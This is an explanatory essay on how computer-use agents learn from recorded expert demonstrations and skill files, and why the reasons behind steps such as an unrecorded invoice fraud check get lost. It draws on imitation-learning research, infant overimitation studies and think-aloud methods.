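# Recovering the reasons behind expert actions when agents learn from screen recordings

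## What a screen recording captures and how agents learn from it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. One way to teach an agent a job is to record someone who already does it well. The recorded run is called a demonstration. Software can turn a demonstration into an action trace, which is an ordered log of clicks, keystrokes and screen states. The agent learns from the trace either through training or by reading instructions that a model has drawn from it.

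A trace records what the expert did, but seldom the rationale for a step, meaning why she took it and when she would skip it or do something else. An agent can often manage without the rationale when a new case resembles the recorded one. When a case differs, the agent needs some way to tell which steps still apply.

### A clerk pays an invoice

Take an invented example. A clerk pays supplier invoices, and her company records her screen while she pays one of them. The action trace comes out roughly like this:

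1. Click the "Amount" heading, which sorts the list of open invoices.
2. Click the supplier's name, which opens the supplier's record with its bank details.
3. Go back to the invoice and press the reload key.
4. Click "Approve payment".
5. Save the invoice as a PDF on the desktop.

Sorting the list is an incidental habit, a step the expert takes that the task does not require. She sorts it because she likes to pay the large invoices first. An agent that learned this could pay the invoices in any order.

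She opens the supplier's record to compare its account number with the one on the invoice, because fraudsters send companies convincing invoices with a changed account number. This is an unstated safety check, a step that guards against a rare failure but that nobody at the company ever wrote down. An agent that knew the reason would compare the numbers before every payment, however many had matched in a row. It would also know what to do in the exception case, where the check fails and the right next action changes. Here, it would leave the payment unapproved and have someone phone the supplier on a number the company already had. The trace contains only the click that opened the record. Comparing two numbers by eye produces no event in a log, and because the numbers matched that day, there was no phone call to record.

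The clerk reloaded the page to work around a bug that showed an out-of-date payment status and could have led to paying twice. The software's maker has since fixed the bug, so an agent that knew this would skip the reload unless the bug returned. The approval is the purpose of the task, and the agent should give it only once the bank details match.

The clerk may have started saving the PDF because an auditor once asked for copies, or because she used to email them to someone who has since left. She may not remember herself. Without knowing the reason, the agent should probably keep saving the file and ask about it, because saving takes a few seconds and a missing record might cause trouble a year later.

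### Training a model on recordings

Recordings can reach an agent by two routes. On the first, they change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The basic method is behavior cloning: training a model to predict the action the expert took in each recorded situation. Write $o_t$ for the screen at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the expert's action at that step. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

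$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Every recorded action has equal weight in this sum, so the click that sorts the clerk's list counts as much as the click that opens the bank details.

The method needs the actions $a_t$, which a plain video does not include. Logging software can save clicks and keystrokes as people work, but collecting demonstrations this way is slow. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites AgentNet, a dataset collected this way, whose 22,000 tasks took six months to annotate and cost more than 32,000 dollars. YouTube already has many screen-recorded tutorials, so two research groups set out to recover the actions from the pixels.

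Both use an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action $a_t$ from the screens before and after it, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$. This is much easier than the agent's task of choosing $a_t$ without seeing what comes next. For example, if a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, the user probably clicked on it.

To get training data for their inverse dynamics model, Song and colleagues had a program browse live web pages, act on them, and save each action with the screens before and after it. This gave them about 600,000 examples without manual labelling. The trained model outputs one of six action types (click, release, scroll, type, wait or move), along with a screen position for clicks, moves and typing, and any typed text. They then sampled tutorial videos at one frame per second, removed talking-head, blurred and zoomed segments, and ran the model on each pair of neighbouring frames.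 This produced 53,125 traces covering 69 applications.

The model got both the action and its details right on 91.7% of held-out examples, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and 72.3% for TongUI, an earlier labelling pipeline. These examples came from the same automated browsing as the training data, so accuracy on real YouTube videos is presumably lower. Label errors matter when training agents. Song and colleagues trained the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on traces from the same set of videos, using each set of labels. Their own labels raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 27.3% to 31.1%, while TongUI's labels lowered it to 23.8%.

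*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) splits the inference into two stages. A first model scans a clip and marks when an action happened and its type, for instance a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. A second model fills in the details of each marked segment, such as the coordinates of the click or the text typed. The group trained both models on recordings with real mouse and keyboard logs, using 154 hours for the first. Beforehand, a separate filter kept only stretches of video where the mouse cursor was visible most of the time, which cut about 10,000 hours to 7,377. The pipeline extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

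The recovered traces leave out many actions and get others wrong. In a test on 23 hours of logged recordings, the first model found 70% of the actions, and 88% of its detections were correct. For the second model, Lu and colleagues had reviewers judge whether each of 500 actions predicted from tutorial videos would plausibly have produced the change on screen, and 65.8% passed. Multiplying 70% by 65.8% suggests that slightly under half of the actions in a tutorial reach the training data with the right details, though this is a rough estimate because the two samples differ.

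The errors also vary by type of action. The detector found 76% of clicks but only 8% of key presses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the faint visual evidence a keystroke leaves. It would very likely miss the clerk's reload. *Watch and Learn* would probably label the reload a "wait", since the page looks the same afterwards and none of the six action types is a shortcut key. Losing a workaround that nobody needs any more is lucky, but a safety check done with a keyboard shortcut would be lost just as easily.

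Training on these patchy traces still helped. Lu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. It completed 9.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified after training on human-annotated demonstrations alone, 13.3% when it first trained on half the video data, and 15.8% when it first trained on all of it. These are 2025 scores for a small model, so the improvement matters more than the scores themselves. The recovered actions may not account for all of that improvement, because the group had noticed that its traces "omit the stepwise rationale" and had GPT-5 write a short explanation for each step before training.

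OSWorld-Verified also tests whether an agent can complete a set task, which is narrower than what the clerk's company would care about. An agent that had learned to skip checking the bank details would score just as well on an invoice task unless the test included a fraudulent invoice.

People who make tutorials perform for a viewer, and many explain as they go. Meta tried recording people doing their ordinary work. In April 2026 it began installing a tool on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screen snapshots for AI training, and told staff in an internal memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work" (Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). Meta paused the programme in June after the whole company had been able to see sensitive data from it (Washenko, *Meta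 is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026). The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta had not disclosed whether it had trained any model on the data (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

A clerk recorded under such a programme is paying an invoice, not teaching someone else to do it, so she has no reason to explain the bank details. If no snapshot is taken while the supplier's record is open, the data will not contain the number she looked at.

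### Turning one recording into a skill file

A model can also use a recorded run without any change to its weights. Song and colleagues found tutorial videos relevant to a task and placed the traces recovered from them in the model's input as worked examples. Success on OSWorld-Verified rose from 43.9% to 45.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 21.8% to 24.3% for OpenAI's o3. Video frames alone improved neither model. Part of the improvement came from adding the recovered actions, and the rest came from adding explanations written by another model. Traces from randomly chosen videos did not change o3's success rate.

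Commercial products take this second route further and replace the trace with a skill file. This is a set of written instructions, drawn from a demonstration, that an agent reads before doing the task. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* defines a skill as a reusable, shareable workflow that can include instructions, examples and code. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a similar format, in which a skill is a folder containing at least a file called skill.md. The file opens with a name and a description of at most 200 characters. Claude, Anthropic's model, uses the description to decide whether the skill fits the request, and reads the rest of the file if it needs to.

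Record & Replay is a recording feature in OpenAI's Codex agent app for Macs. It appeared in the release notes for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) on June 18, 2026. The user starts a recording, does the task once, and stops the recording. According to OpenAI's product guide, *Record & Replay*, Codex observes "the actions and window content needed to learn the workflow". The guide doesn't mention a microphone or spoken narration. Codex then drafts a skill that describes the steps, when to use it, what inputs the user has to supply, and how to check that the task was done correctly.

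Users can still supply reasons, but they have to type them. OpenAI recommends that, before recording, users tell Codex the goal and which inputs might vary. Afterwards, it recommends refining the skill to bring out "hidden preferences that matter", such as naming conventions, field defaults and decision points. The clerk would have to realize that her fraud check was worth mentioning and describe it at one of these two stages.

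If she does not, the draft might contain a step like "open the supplier's record", with no mention of what to look for there. The part on verifying the result may not help either, because a natural test would be that the invoice now shows as paid, which it also would if the money went to a fraudster. Codex can also do the task through browser actions or installed plugins instead of replaying the clicks. An agent that approves payments through a plugin for the accounting system has no obvious use for an instruction to open a page, so it could reasonably skip the step. If the skill file included the reason for the step, which is to compare the account numbers and not pay if they differ, the agent could make the same comparison by whatever means it had.

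Anthropic's Record a skill followed about a month later. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported on July 21 that the feature was rolling out. It works in Cowork, part of the Claude app for Mac. The user records a session of up to about ten minutes, and Claude receives the screen video, clicks, typing and voice. Claude then proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, which the user can read before saving.

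Narration is optional, since the user can mute the microphone, but Anthropic advises people to talk while they record, explaining that speech supplies context missing from the screen, "like why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". This is close to asking for the rationale, though how much of it people say aloud while they work is a separate question. Whatever the clerk says has to make it into the skill file, because Anthropic keeps a set of screenshots from the session but not the video or audio. If Claude leaves her remark about changed account numbers out of the draft and she saves the draft without noticing, nobody can go back to the recording to recover it.

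OpenAI also tells users to use realistic inputs but avoid secrets and sensitive data, and Anthropic tells them not to display sensitive information while recording. This advice is sensible, but it creates a problem for the clerk, whose fraud check consists of looking at a supplier's bank details. If she follows it strictly, she may well skip the supplier's record during the demonstration, or use a made-up supplier whose details she has no reason to check, and the resulting skill would then lack even the click that opens the record.

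A skill file has a clear advantage over trained weights because people can read it. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes the product of a recording as an "inspectable, editable skill", and a clerk who finds "reload the page" in hers can delete the line. A missing line is harder to spot. The draft comes from a single run, and on an ordinary day the account numbers match, so the recording gives Claude or Codex no example of the clerk refusing a payment. She would have to notice that refusals are missing from the instructions.

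## Why the same recording fits several reasons

Suppose the company records the clerk paying 50 invoices instead of one, and she opens the supplier's record every time. The recordings fit at least two explanations. She may be checking the account number, or she may be acting out of habit, perhaps because an older version of the software showed the due date there.

Behavior cloning can't tell these apart as long as the numbers match. To see why, write each explanation as a policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. Under $\pi_{\text{habit}}$, the clerk opens the record and then approves the payment whatever the record shows. Under $\pi_{\text{check}}$, she opens the record, approves if the numbers match, and holds the payment if they differ. Over $N$ recordings, their scores on the behavior cloning objective differ by

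$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{check}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{habit}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is her action at step $t$ of recording $i$, and $h_{i,t}$ is everything recorded up to that point. On an invoice with matching numbers, both policies give the same probability to each action, so each fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The gap stays at zero however many such invoices the company adds.

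A model may still rate one explanation as more likely. If its training data included articles about invoice fraud, it may well classify the click as a check. But that rating is based on other data, and the recordings provide no evidence for or against it.

### A check that fails once in 200 payments

If the account numbers differ on 1 invoice in 200, independently of other invoices, the chance that 50 recordings contain no mismatch is $(199/200)^{50}$, or about 78%. The company would need 139 recordings for a better than even chance of catching at least one mismatch, and about 600 for a 95% chance. If the numbers differed only once in 10,000 payments, a 95% chance would take about 30,000 recordings.

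One recorded mismatch may not reveal the clerk's reason either. She would leave the invoice unapproved and pick up the phone, so the recording would show only that she opened a page and then left it, as she might when going to lunch. Whoever prepares the data might discard the recording as an unfinished run. Even if it is kept, a model that ignores the account numbers and always approves will predict her decision correctly on 199 invoices out of 200. It would be just as accurate on new recordings, but it would pay every fraudulent invoice.

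If the recordings contain no mismatch, the agent also has no example of how to handle one. Even if it correctly guesses that the click is a fraud check, it might respond to two different account numbers by emailing the address printed on the invoice to ask whether the new account is right. If the invoice is fraudulent, that email would reach the fraudster, who would confirm the account.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe the general form of this gap. Some situations may never come up while the expert is working, and a learner that reaches one, sometimes through its own mistakes, has no demonstration of how to recover. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, the expected number of errors over a task of $T$ steps can grow as fast as $T^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar screens where more mistakes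 are likely. If the expert can label the situations the learner actually reaches, the bound falls to about $T\varepsilon$. For a 20-step task with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this lowers the worst case from 0.4 expected errors to 0.02, though many tasks are more forgiving.

### More recordings of the same clerk

More recordings help with some questions. If the clerk sorts the list in 48 recordings, forgets in two, and all 50 payments go through, sorting is evidently not needed to make a payment.

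But by the same reasoning, the fraud check would also seem unnecessary. On a busy day she might skip checking the supplier's record for a company she has paid every month for years, and that payment would go through too. A successful run without a step shows only that the step wasn't needed that time. If the step guards against a rare failure, nearly every run without it will succeed. And if she never skips either step, both appear in every recording, so their frequency can't be used to tell them apart.

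Recordings of other people can provide information that hers cannot. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) contains traces of 16 people, eight sighted and eight blind or with low vision, who each did the same 60 tasks on Windows. One task was to put a ten-inch frying pan in an online shopping cart. One sighted participant mostly typed and took 40 actions, another mostly scrolled and clicked and took 291, and a third mixed the two approaches and took 61. An agent that saw all three could reasonably conclude that the choice between typing and scrolling doesn't matter.

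The same dataset also shows how this comparison can go wrong. The blind and low-vision participants often repeated an action to confirm that it had worked, which slowed them down but reduced wrong or premature actions. Sighted participants rarely did this because they could see the result. In a pool of mostly sighted users' traces, the repeated action would look like one person's quirk, although the sighted users were probably making the same check with a glance. Colleagues can also share a useless habit because they learned the job from the same predecessor.

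### Causal confusion

An agent that copies the right visible steps can still learn to take them in response to the wrong thing, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive by predicting a human driver's actions. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driving very well. On the road it fails and the second network drives better, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

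To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the learner's input in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they drew it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Across the tasks they reported, policies with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it or never caught up. In Pong, the policies with it predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored fewer points. They also cited earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues, in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them, but drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

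The clerk's recordings allow a similar shortcut. She approves a payment right after she visits the supplier's record, so a cloned agent could learn to approve whenever it has just opened the record. It would perform the visible part of her fraud check every time, but pay regardless of the numbers. Testing it on more of her ordinary recordings wouldn't expose the problem.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal reading. They argue that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could see everything that influenced the expert, so behavior cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation. They instead blame limited data or a model too restricted to represent what the expert does. They call the problem covariate shift, meaning that the learner meets a different mix of situations from the one it trained on. They also found that plain behavior cloning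 did very well on the usual benchmarks, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy.

They do accept that unlimited data would not be enough if something the learner cannot see influences the expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who reacts to honking while the learner has only a camera. If the video of the clerk's work shows both account numbers, enough recorded mismatches could in principle teach an agent to compare them, though at 1 in 200 they would take a long time to collect. But if she saves the PDF because of something an auditor said three years ago, no number of screen recordings will contain the reason.

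Later work has produced partial remedies, mostly for robots. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that should pick up a cup but learns to locate it by looking at a nearby bowl, which fails when someone moves the bowl. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) has the robot learn which parts of its camera image to use, and the robot's policy performed better than the same kind of policy without this selection. The method can't try every combination, because the image representation has 153,600 components and each can be included or excluded. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the learner's attention using recordings of where a person was looking. For the clerk, eye tracking could show that she looked from one account number to the other, but not what she does when they differ.

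Large pretrained models have not solved the problem. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes visual robustness as unsolved in robot policies built on pretrained vision and language models. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known instance has needed either its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another.

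That paper also describes a case where even unlimited data would not help. An existing policy proposes a robot's movement, and a second model learns the correction, defined as the operator's movement minus the proposed one. Because the second model receives the proposed movement as input, it can reproduce that part of the correction by copying the input, without learning when the proposal needs correcting. More data doesn't remove this shortcut, because it is an exact solution to the training problem.

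### What computer-use agents copy and leave out

There is less direct evidence on computer-use agents. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on Google Slides tasks, with and without a recorded demonstration in its input. On 42 tasks with precise written descriptions, demonstrations made no overall difference, with pass rates between 85.7% and 88.1% in every condition.

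That average combines losses on some tasks with gains on others. The agent passed two tasks in all three attempts with only the written description, but never when it also had a demonstration, in any of the four formats. These demonstrations contained coordinates or colors that did not match the new task, and the agent presumably followed them. Three other tasks improved because the demonstration showed a route through the menus that the agent had not found by itself. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, a plain list of the recorded steps raised the pass rate from 76.7% to 86.0%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Grouping the steps under labelled subgoals helped more.

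So details that don't carry over can do damage, but two tasks are too few to show how often they do. Xing and colleagues tested one older model in one application and graded only the finished result, as in OSWorld-Verified.

In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed Multi-level Action Parsing, which labels a trace at four levels, from single inputs up to the goals they serve. They applied it to 30 tasks in the A11y-CUA data, which includes traces of both people and agents. The agents usually reached the same main goal as the people, but their traces showed less correcting, help-seeking and recovery. The agent using an ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard pursued 45 distinct goals, compared with 86 for the sighted participants.

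These agents received the same written instructions as the participants but no demonstrations, so the study can't show that learning from recordings removes recovery behavior.

The gap between 45 and 86 also overstates the difference between the agent and people. Eight sighted people supplied 240 traces and the agent supplied 30, and eight people will come up with more side goals than any one of them would. Goals per trace are a fairer comparison, at 1.17 for the agent working through a screen reader and about 1.5 for people. Some human corrections may only fix typing slips that an agent doesn't make. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues leave representing errors and recovery properly to future work.

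The ordinary-screen agent checked things more often than sighted users did, which goes against the general pattern. This checking didn't always help. *A11y-CUA Dataset* reports that agents repeatedly completed every step of a task except the final click on "Save" or "Apply".

Human recordings are an obvious source of recovery behavior for agents that lack it, but only if the recordings show things going wrong. Someone recording a demonstration for a skill file will probably start again after a mistake and keep the take without errors.

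### How people handle the same problem

Human learners also see what others do without being told why. In 2002 the psychologists Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported that 14-month-old infants use a demonstrator's circumstances to work out which actions are worth copying. A woman switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Infants copied this more often when her hands were free than when she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers proposed that infants assumed she had some reason to use her head when her hands were free, but no choice when they were occupied. The clerk's reload resembles the blanket case, because a bug forced it on her.

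Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the woman's hands were free, and four of 14 did when they were not. But the group suspected that the odd sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket had distracted the infants from what she did with her head. Distraction and reasoning about the woman's constraints could both explain the original data, so the group tested a case where the two explanations led to different predictions. The woman wore the blanket through a five-minute warm-up so that the infants got used to it. Her hands were still full, so infants who reason about constraints should still have ignored the head touch, but 11 of 15 copied it.

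*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found no significant difference between infants who saw the demonstrator's hands covered, 10 of 20 of whom copied the head touch, and those who saw the hands visible, 4 of 10 of whom did. This counts against the idea that infants reason about circumstances. Paulus and colleagues had proposed that infants copy when the demonstrator's posture matches their own, but Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that those results have other explanations too. With groups this small, it seems safest to say that nobody has established how infants choose what to copy.

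Evidence that children copy useless steps is much stronger. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a tool into a hole in the top, where a barrier blocked it from the reward, and then reached the reward through a hole in the front. The box had an opaque version and a clear version, and the clear one let learners see that the first step was useless. The table gives the median share of tool insertions that went into the useless hole.

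| Learners | Box they met first | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Opaque | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees | Clear | 8% | 0% |
| Children | Opaque | 71% | 80% |
| Children | Clear | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box often copied the useless step, and mostly dropped it once they could see inside. Those that began with the clear box mostly kept skipping the step when the box was opaque, so they had apparently learned something about the mechanism. A screen recording is more like the opaque box, since it shows the expert's movements and the result but often not what connects them.

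The children kept copying even when they could see the barrier. The experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room, so they were probably not just trying to please her. Adults do it too. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a similar box in a public area of Edinburgh Zoo and had an actor pose as a visitor and open it. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all the useless steps, without knowing they were in an experiment. Psychologists call this behavior overimitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, studies have confirmed it in several cultures but found no evidence of it in other apes.

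Psychologists disagree about why children copy unnecessary steps. One explanation listed in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* is that children wrongly believe the step is necessary. Horner and Whiten thought the children more likely saw the step as intentional, partly because the demonstrator had performed it three times before their first turn. That assumption would often be sensible, since a deliberate step by a competent adult usually has a purpose. But *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* points out that demonstrators also do inefficient things out of habit, by mistake or for lack of experience.

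Horner and Whiten contrast their result with an earlier one by Want and Harris, in which three-year-olds did leave out the useless actions. In that earlier study, the demonstrator said "Oops" after each useless action. The children also saw only one demonstration, so the word may not account for the whole difference. Still, a clerk who muttered "that bug again" as she reloaded the page would give an agent the same kind of help.

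## Having the expert think aloud while recording

A think-aloud protocol, in which people are recorded saying what they are thinking while they do a task, is a way to get more remarks like the clerk's "that bug again". Psychologists have long used the procedure to study problem solving. They found that people told to say what they are thinking mostly leave out their reasons, while people told to say why they are doing something give reasons but may start doing the task differently.

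### Voicing a thought and explaining a step

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) bases its account of verbal reports on short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at any moment. People can report those things directly, along with whatever they still remember having attended to. They have to infer anything else. The paper distinguishes three levels of verbalization by how much mental work a person does between having a thought and saying it. The clerk's remarks in this table are invented.

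| Level | What the speaker does | What the clerk might say | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices a thought that is already in words or numbers | "Four, four, one, seven" | None |
| 2 | Puts an image or other wordless thought into words | "The one near the top" | Slower, but the same steps |
| 3 | Picks out certain kinds of thought, or works out something she was not attending to | "I open this because fraudsters change account numbers" | The steps may change |

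If the clerk already has fraud in mind when she opens the supplier's record, mentioning it takes little extra work and should barely change how she does the task. But Ericsson and Simon report that people thinking aloud generally don't give their motives or reasons unless the instructions ask for them.

The standard think-aloud instructions deliberately leave out any request for reasons. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) describes telling people to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts, without describing or explaining them to anyone. Because the habit of explaining is hard to drop, the paper recommends practice on simple problems first, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone doing this properly says things like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". The speech comes in fragments, and the speaker rarely goes back to correct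 it.

A clerk who followed these instructions might say "Northgate, 4417, yep, approve". She doesn't mention fraud, but her words help to distinguish a fraud check from a leftover habit, which a silent recording could not do. A clerk who opened the record out of habit would have little reason to read out the account number, so hearing it is good evidence that this clerk is checking it. Someone who knows about invoice fraud would then have to supply the reason for the check. Ericsson and Simon accept that such speech is an incomplete record, and say that interpreting it requires a separate analysis of how the task could be done.

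### Does talking change the work?

Ericsson and Simon's 1980 review includes several comparisons between thinking aloud and working silently. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while they learned which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 did the same problems in silence. The two groups solved about as many problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while looking for logic proofs with 64 who worked silently. Both groups tried essentially the same routes.

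In one of Ericsson's own experiments, however, people who thought aloud made more moves than silent ones on the first few rounds of a sliding-tile puzzle, perhaps because they planned less. The silent group also entered its moves by keyboard instead of telling them to the experimenter, so thinking aloud may not have caused the difference.

Asking for reasons has clearer effects. Gagné and Smith had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another. Those who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey found that people who gave their reasons silently improved just as much as those who spoke, so having to find a reason was apparently enough to change their behavior.

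A study by Baranowski is closer to the clerk's situation because it used skilled professionals. Clinical psychologists made two rounds of judgments, and in the second round some of them had to talk as they worked while an experimenter asked for more explanation where it seemed necessary. Those who talked took two or three times as long as they would have in silence. Their second-round judgments also matched their first-round ones less closely than those of colleagues who stayed silent, which suggests that they weighed the evidence differently while talking.

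Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the distinction more broadly with a meta-analysis of 94 studies. According to the summary in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), plain thinking aloud did not affect how well people performed, but asking for more, such as explanations, improved performance. Both kinds of instruction tended to lengthen the task. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the result agrees with the separate experiments above.

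Double and Birney also describe an exception. Older adults who thought aloud on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that uses visual patterns, scored an average of 11 IQ points higher, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults did not improve, and nobody knows why the older ones did.

The extra time that thinking aloud takes is probably tolerable for a short recording. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports that tasks took about 20% longer in ten remote usability studies with 423 participants, who also rated the tasks as slightly less easy when they had to talk.

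Explaining her actions may improve the clerk's work, but the recording is supposed to show how she normally does the job. According to Ericsson and Simon, people who have to explain themselves tend to switch to more orderly strategies that are easier to put into words. The clerk might stop sorting the list because she feels silly defending it, which would do no harm. She might also stop saving the PDF because she can't remember why she does it, and then an agent would never learn about a step that an auditor may once have asked for.

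Anthropic advises users of Record a skill to explain why they skip a step, so its advice carries this risk. One precaution would be to record the job twice, first with plain thinking aloud and then with explanations, then compare the actions and ask the expert about any step that appears only in the first recording.

### What practised experts leave out

The clerk has paid thousands of invoices, and after that much practice she can no longer report some of her thinking. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program. A beginner works through a procedure one step at a time, and each intermediate result passes through short-term memory, where she can notice it and talk about it. With enough repetition, the procedure runs much faster and she notices only the final result. They conclude that a novice may be able to describe a process that an expert no longer can.

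In an experiment by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams, all scrambled in the same way. They came to rely on the pattern, and when an anagram had several solutions they chose the one that fitted it, but they did not report noticing it. They did notice the pattern when the scrambling was more complicated.

The clerk's glance at the bank details could easily have become automatic in the same way. She may recognize the last four digits of a regular supplier's account as quickly as she recognizes a face. Recognition can take as little as a twentieth of a second, and its intermediate steps never enter short-term memory. She might then say "okay", or carry on talking about the next invoice. Telling her to speak more would not help much, because at that moment she has no thought about fraud to put into words.

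A wrong number would probably get her attention. She would stop, say something like "hang on, that's not their account", and perhaps talk through what to do next. So thinking aloud is most informative about the fraud check when the check fails, which happened with 1 invoice in 200 in the earlier example. But Ericsson and Simon also found that people tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding, so even then she might say "hang on" and nothing more for a minute.

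In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon are more encouraging about experts. They cite studies in which experts thinking aloud voiced plenty of planning, evaluation and reasoning, and they say these experts had not automated their thinking. Much of this work follows Adriaan de Groot, who had strong chess players think aloud while choosing moves in positions from unfamiliar games. Even a master has to think deliberately about such a position, but paying a regular supplier mostly doesn't require that, so this evidence doesn't show that the clerk would mention her check.

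But de Groot's method suggests a way to get the clerk to mention the check. The company could choose the cases for the recording session and include a practice invoice with a changed account number. It could also record someone who learned the job last month and still has to think about each step, although a newcomer may not have learned the check at all. Planting a bad invoice requires whoever prepares the session to suspect that bank details matter, so it wouldn't reveal a check that only the clerk had thought of.

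### Software that encourages people to talk

Two research prototypes have applied thinking aloud, a method from the psychology laboratory, to work in ordinary software. In *Think-Aloud Computing*, Krosnick, Anderson and colleagues (2021) wanted to preserve knowledge that would help a colleague continue someone's work. They first had 12 people write code, make slides or build 3D models for 15 minutes while talking. Participants had to imagine that they or a colleague would return to the work. Because this instruction invites explanation, they were not thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's strict sense. Participants made between 17 and 170 utterances, with a median of 61.

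One 3D modeller explained that the next person to work on a model needs to know why an angle is ten degrees before changing it. They can freely make it twelve if the choice was arbitrary, but changing it breaks the design if the part has to fit against another one. An agent similarly needs to know the reasons for the clerk's steps.

The group then built a small widget that stays on screen while people work. Coloured wedges fill up as the user talks, showing how much she has said in total, about her intentions and about her process. She can press buttons to mark problems, to-do items and anything important. The software sorts speech by simple keywords, so "this is meant to" counts as an intention, and she can click to correct mistakes. The widget also pulses when she may have something worth saying. Several undo commands in a row make the intention wedge pulse, because she has probably changed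 her mind for a reason, and a swear word makes the buttons pulse.

Meanwhile the software transcribes her speech and records the screen and the commands she uses. A review window lines these up by time, so a reader can see what was on the screen when she made a remark.

Krosnick and colleagues tested this on 12 new participants, who each did one task with the widget and a similar one with ordinary written notes, for 25 minutes each. The median participant spoke 172 utterances, a faster rate than in the earlier study. The tasks and instructions also differed between the studies, so the widget may not be the reason.

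Participants mentioned things aloud that they didn't write down, such as alternatives they had considered, why they had opened a website, how they tracked down a problem, and when a result looked right. They also voiced small decisions as they made them. One modeller called a ten-degree taper "aggressive" and settled on six or seven. A click log would contain only the final value. These remarks are the best evidence here that speech can recover some of the reasons for steps in everyday software, though people designing something new had more decisions to talk about than someone paying an invoice.

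Half the participants found documenting their work low-effort with either method. Modellers liked not having to leave the modelling program to type, while some programmers found it awkward to switch between explaining code and writing it. One participant complained of "a lot of garbage" in the transcript, and several were unsure what was worth saying. Most put little effort into labels. The researchers did not test whether anyone else could use the recordings, so we can only guess at their value to a colleague or an agent.

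*PointAloud* (Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) tied speech more closely to what is on the screen. Its prototype is a program for marking up floor plans. As the user talks, a language model starts a new note in the transcript whenever the topic changes, then summarizes and labels each note. The software pins the note where the mouse pointer was, stores the pointer's path during the remark, and highlights the parts of the plan the user mentioned. Short prompts appear beside the pointer when the user pauses and in response to what the user says.

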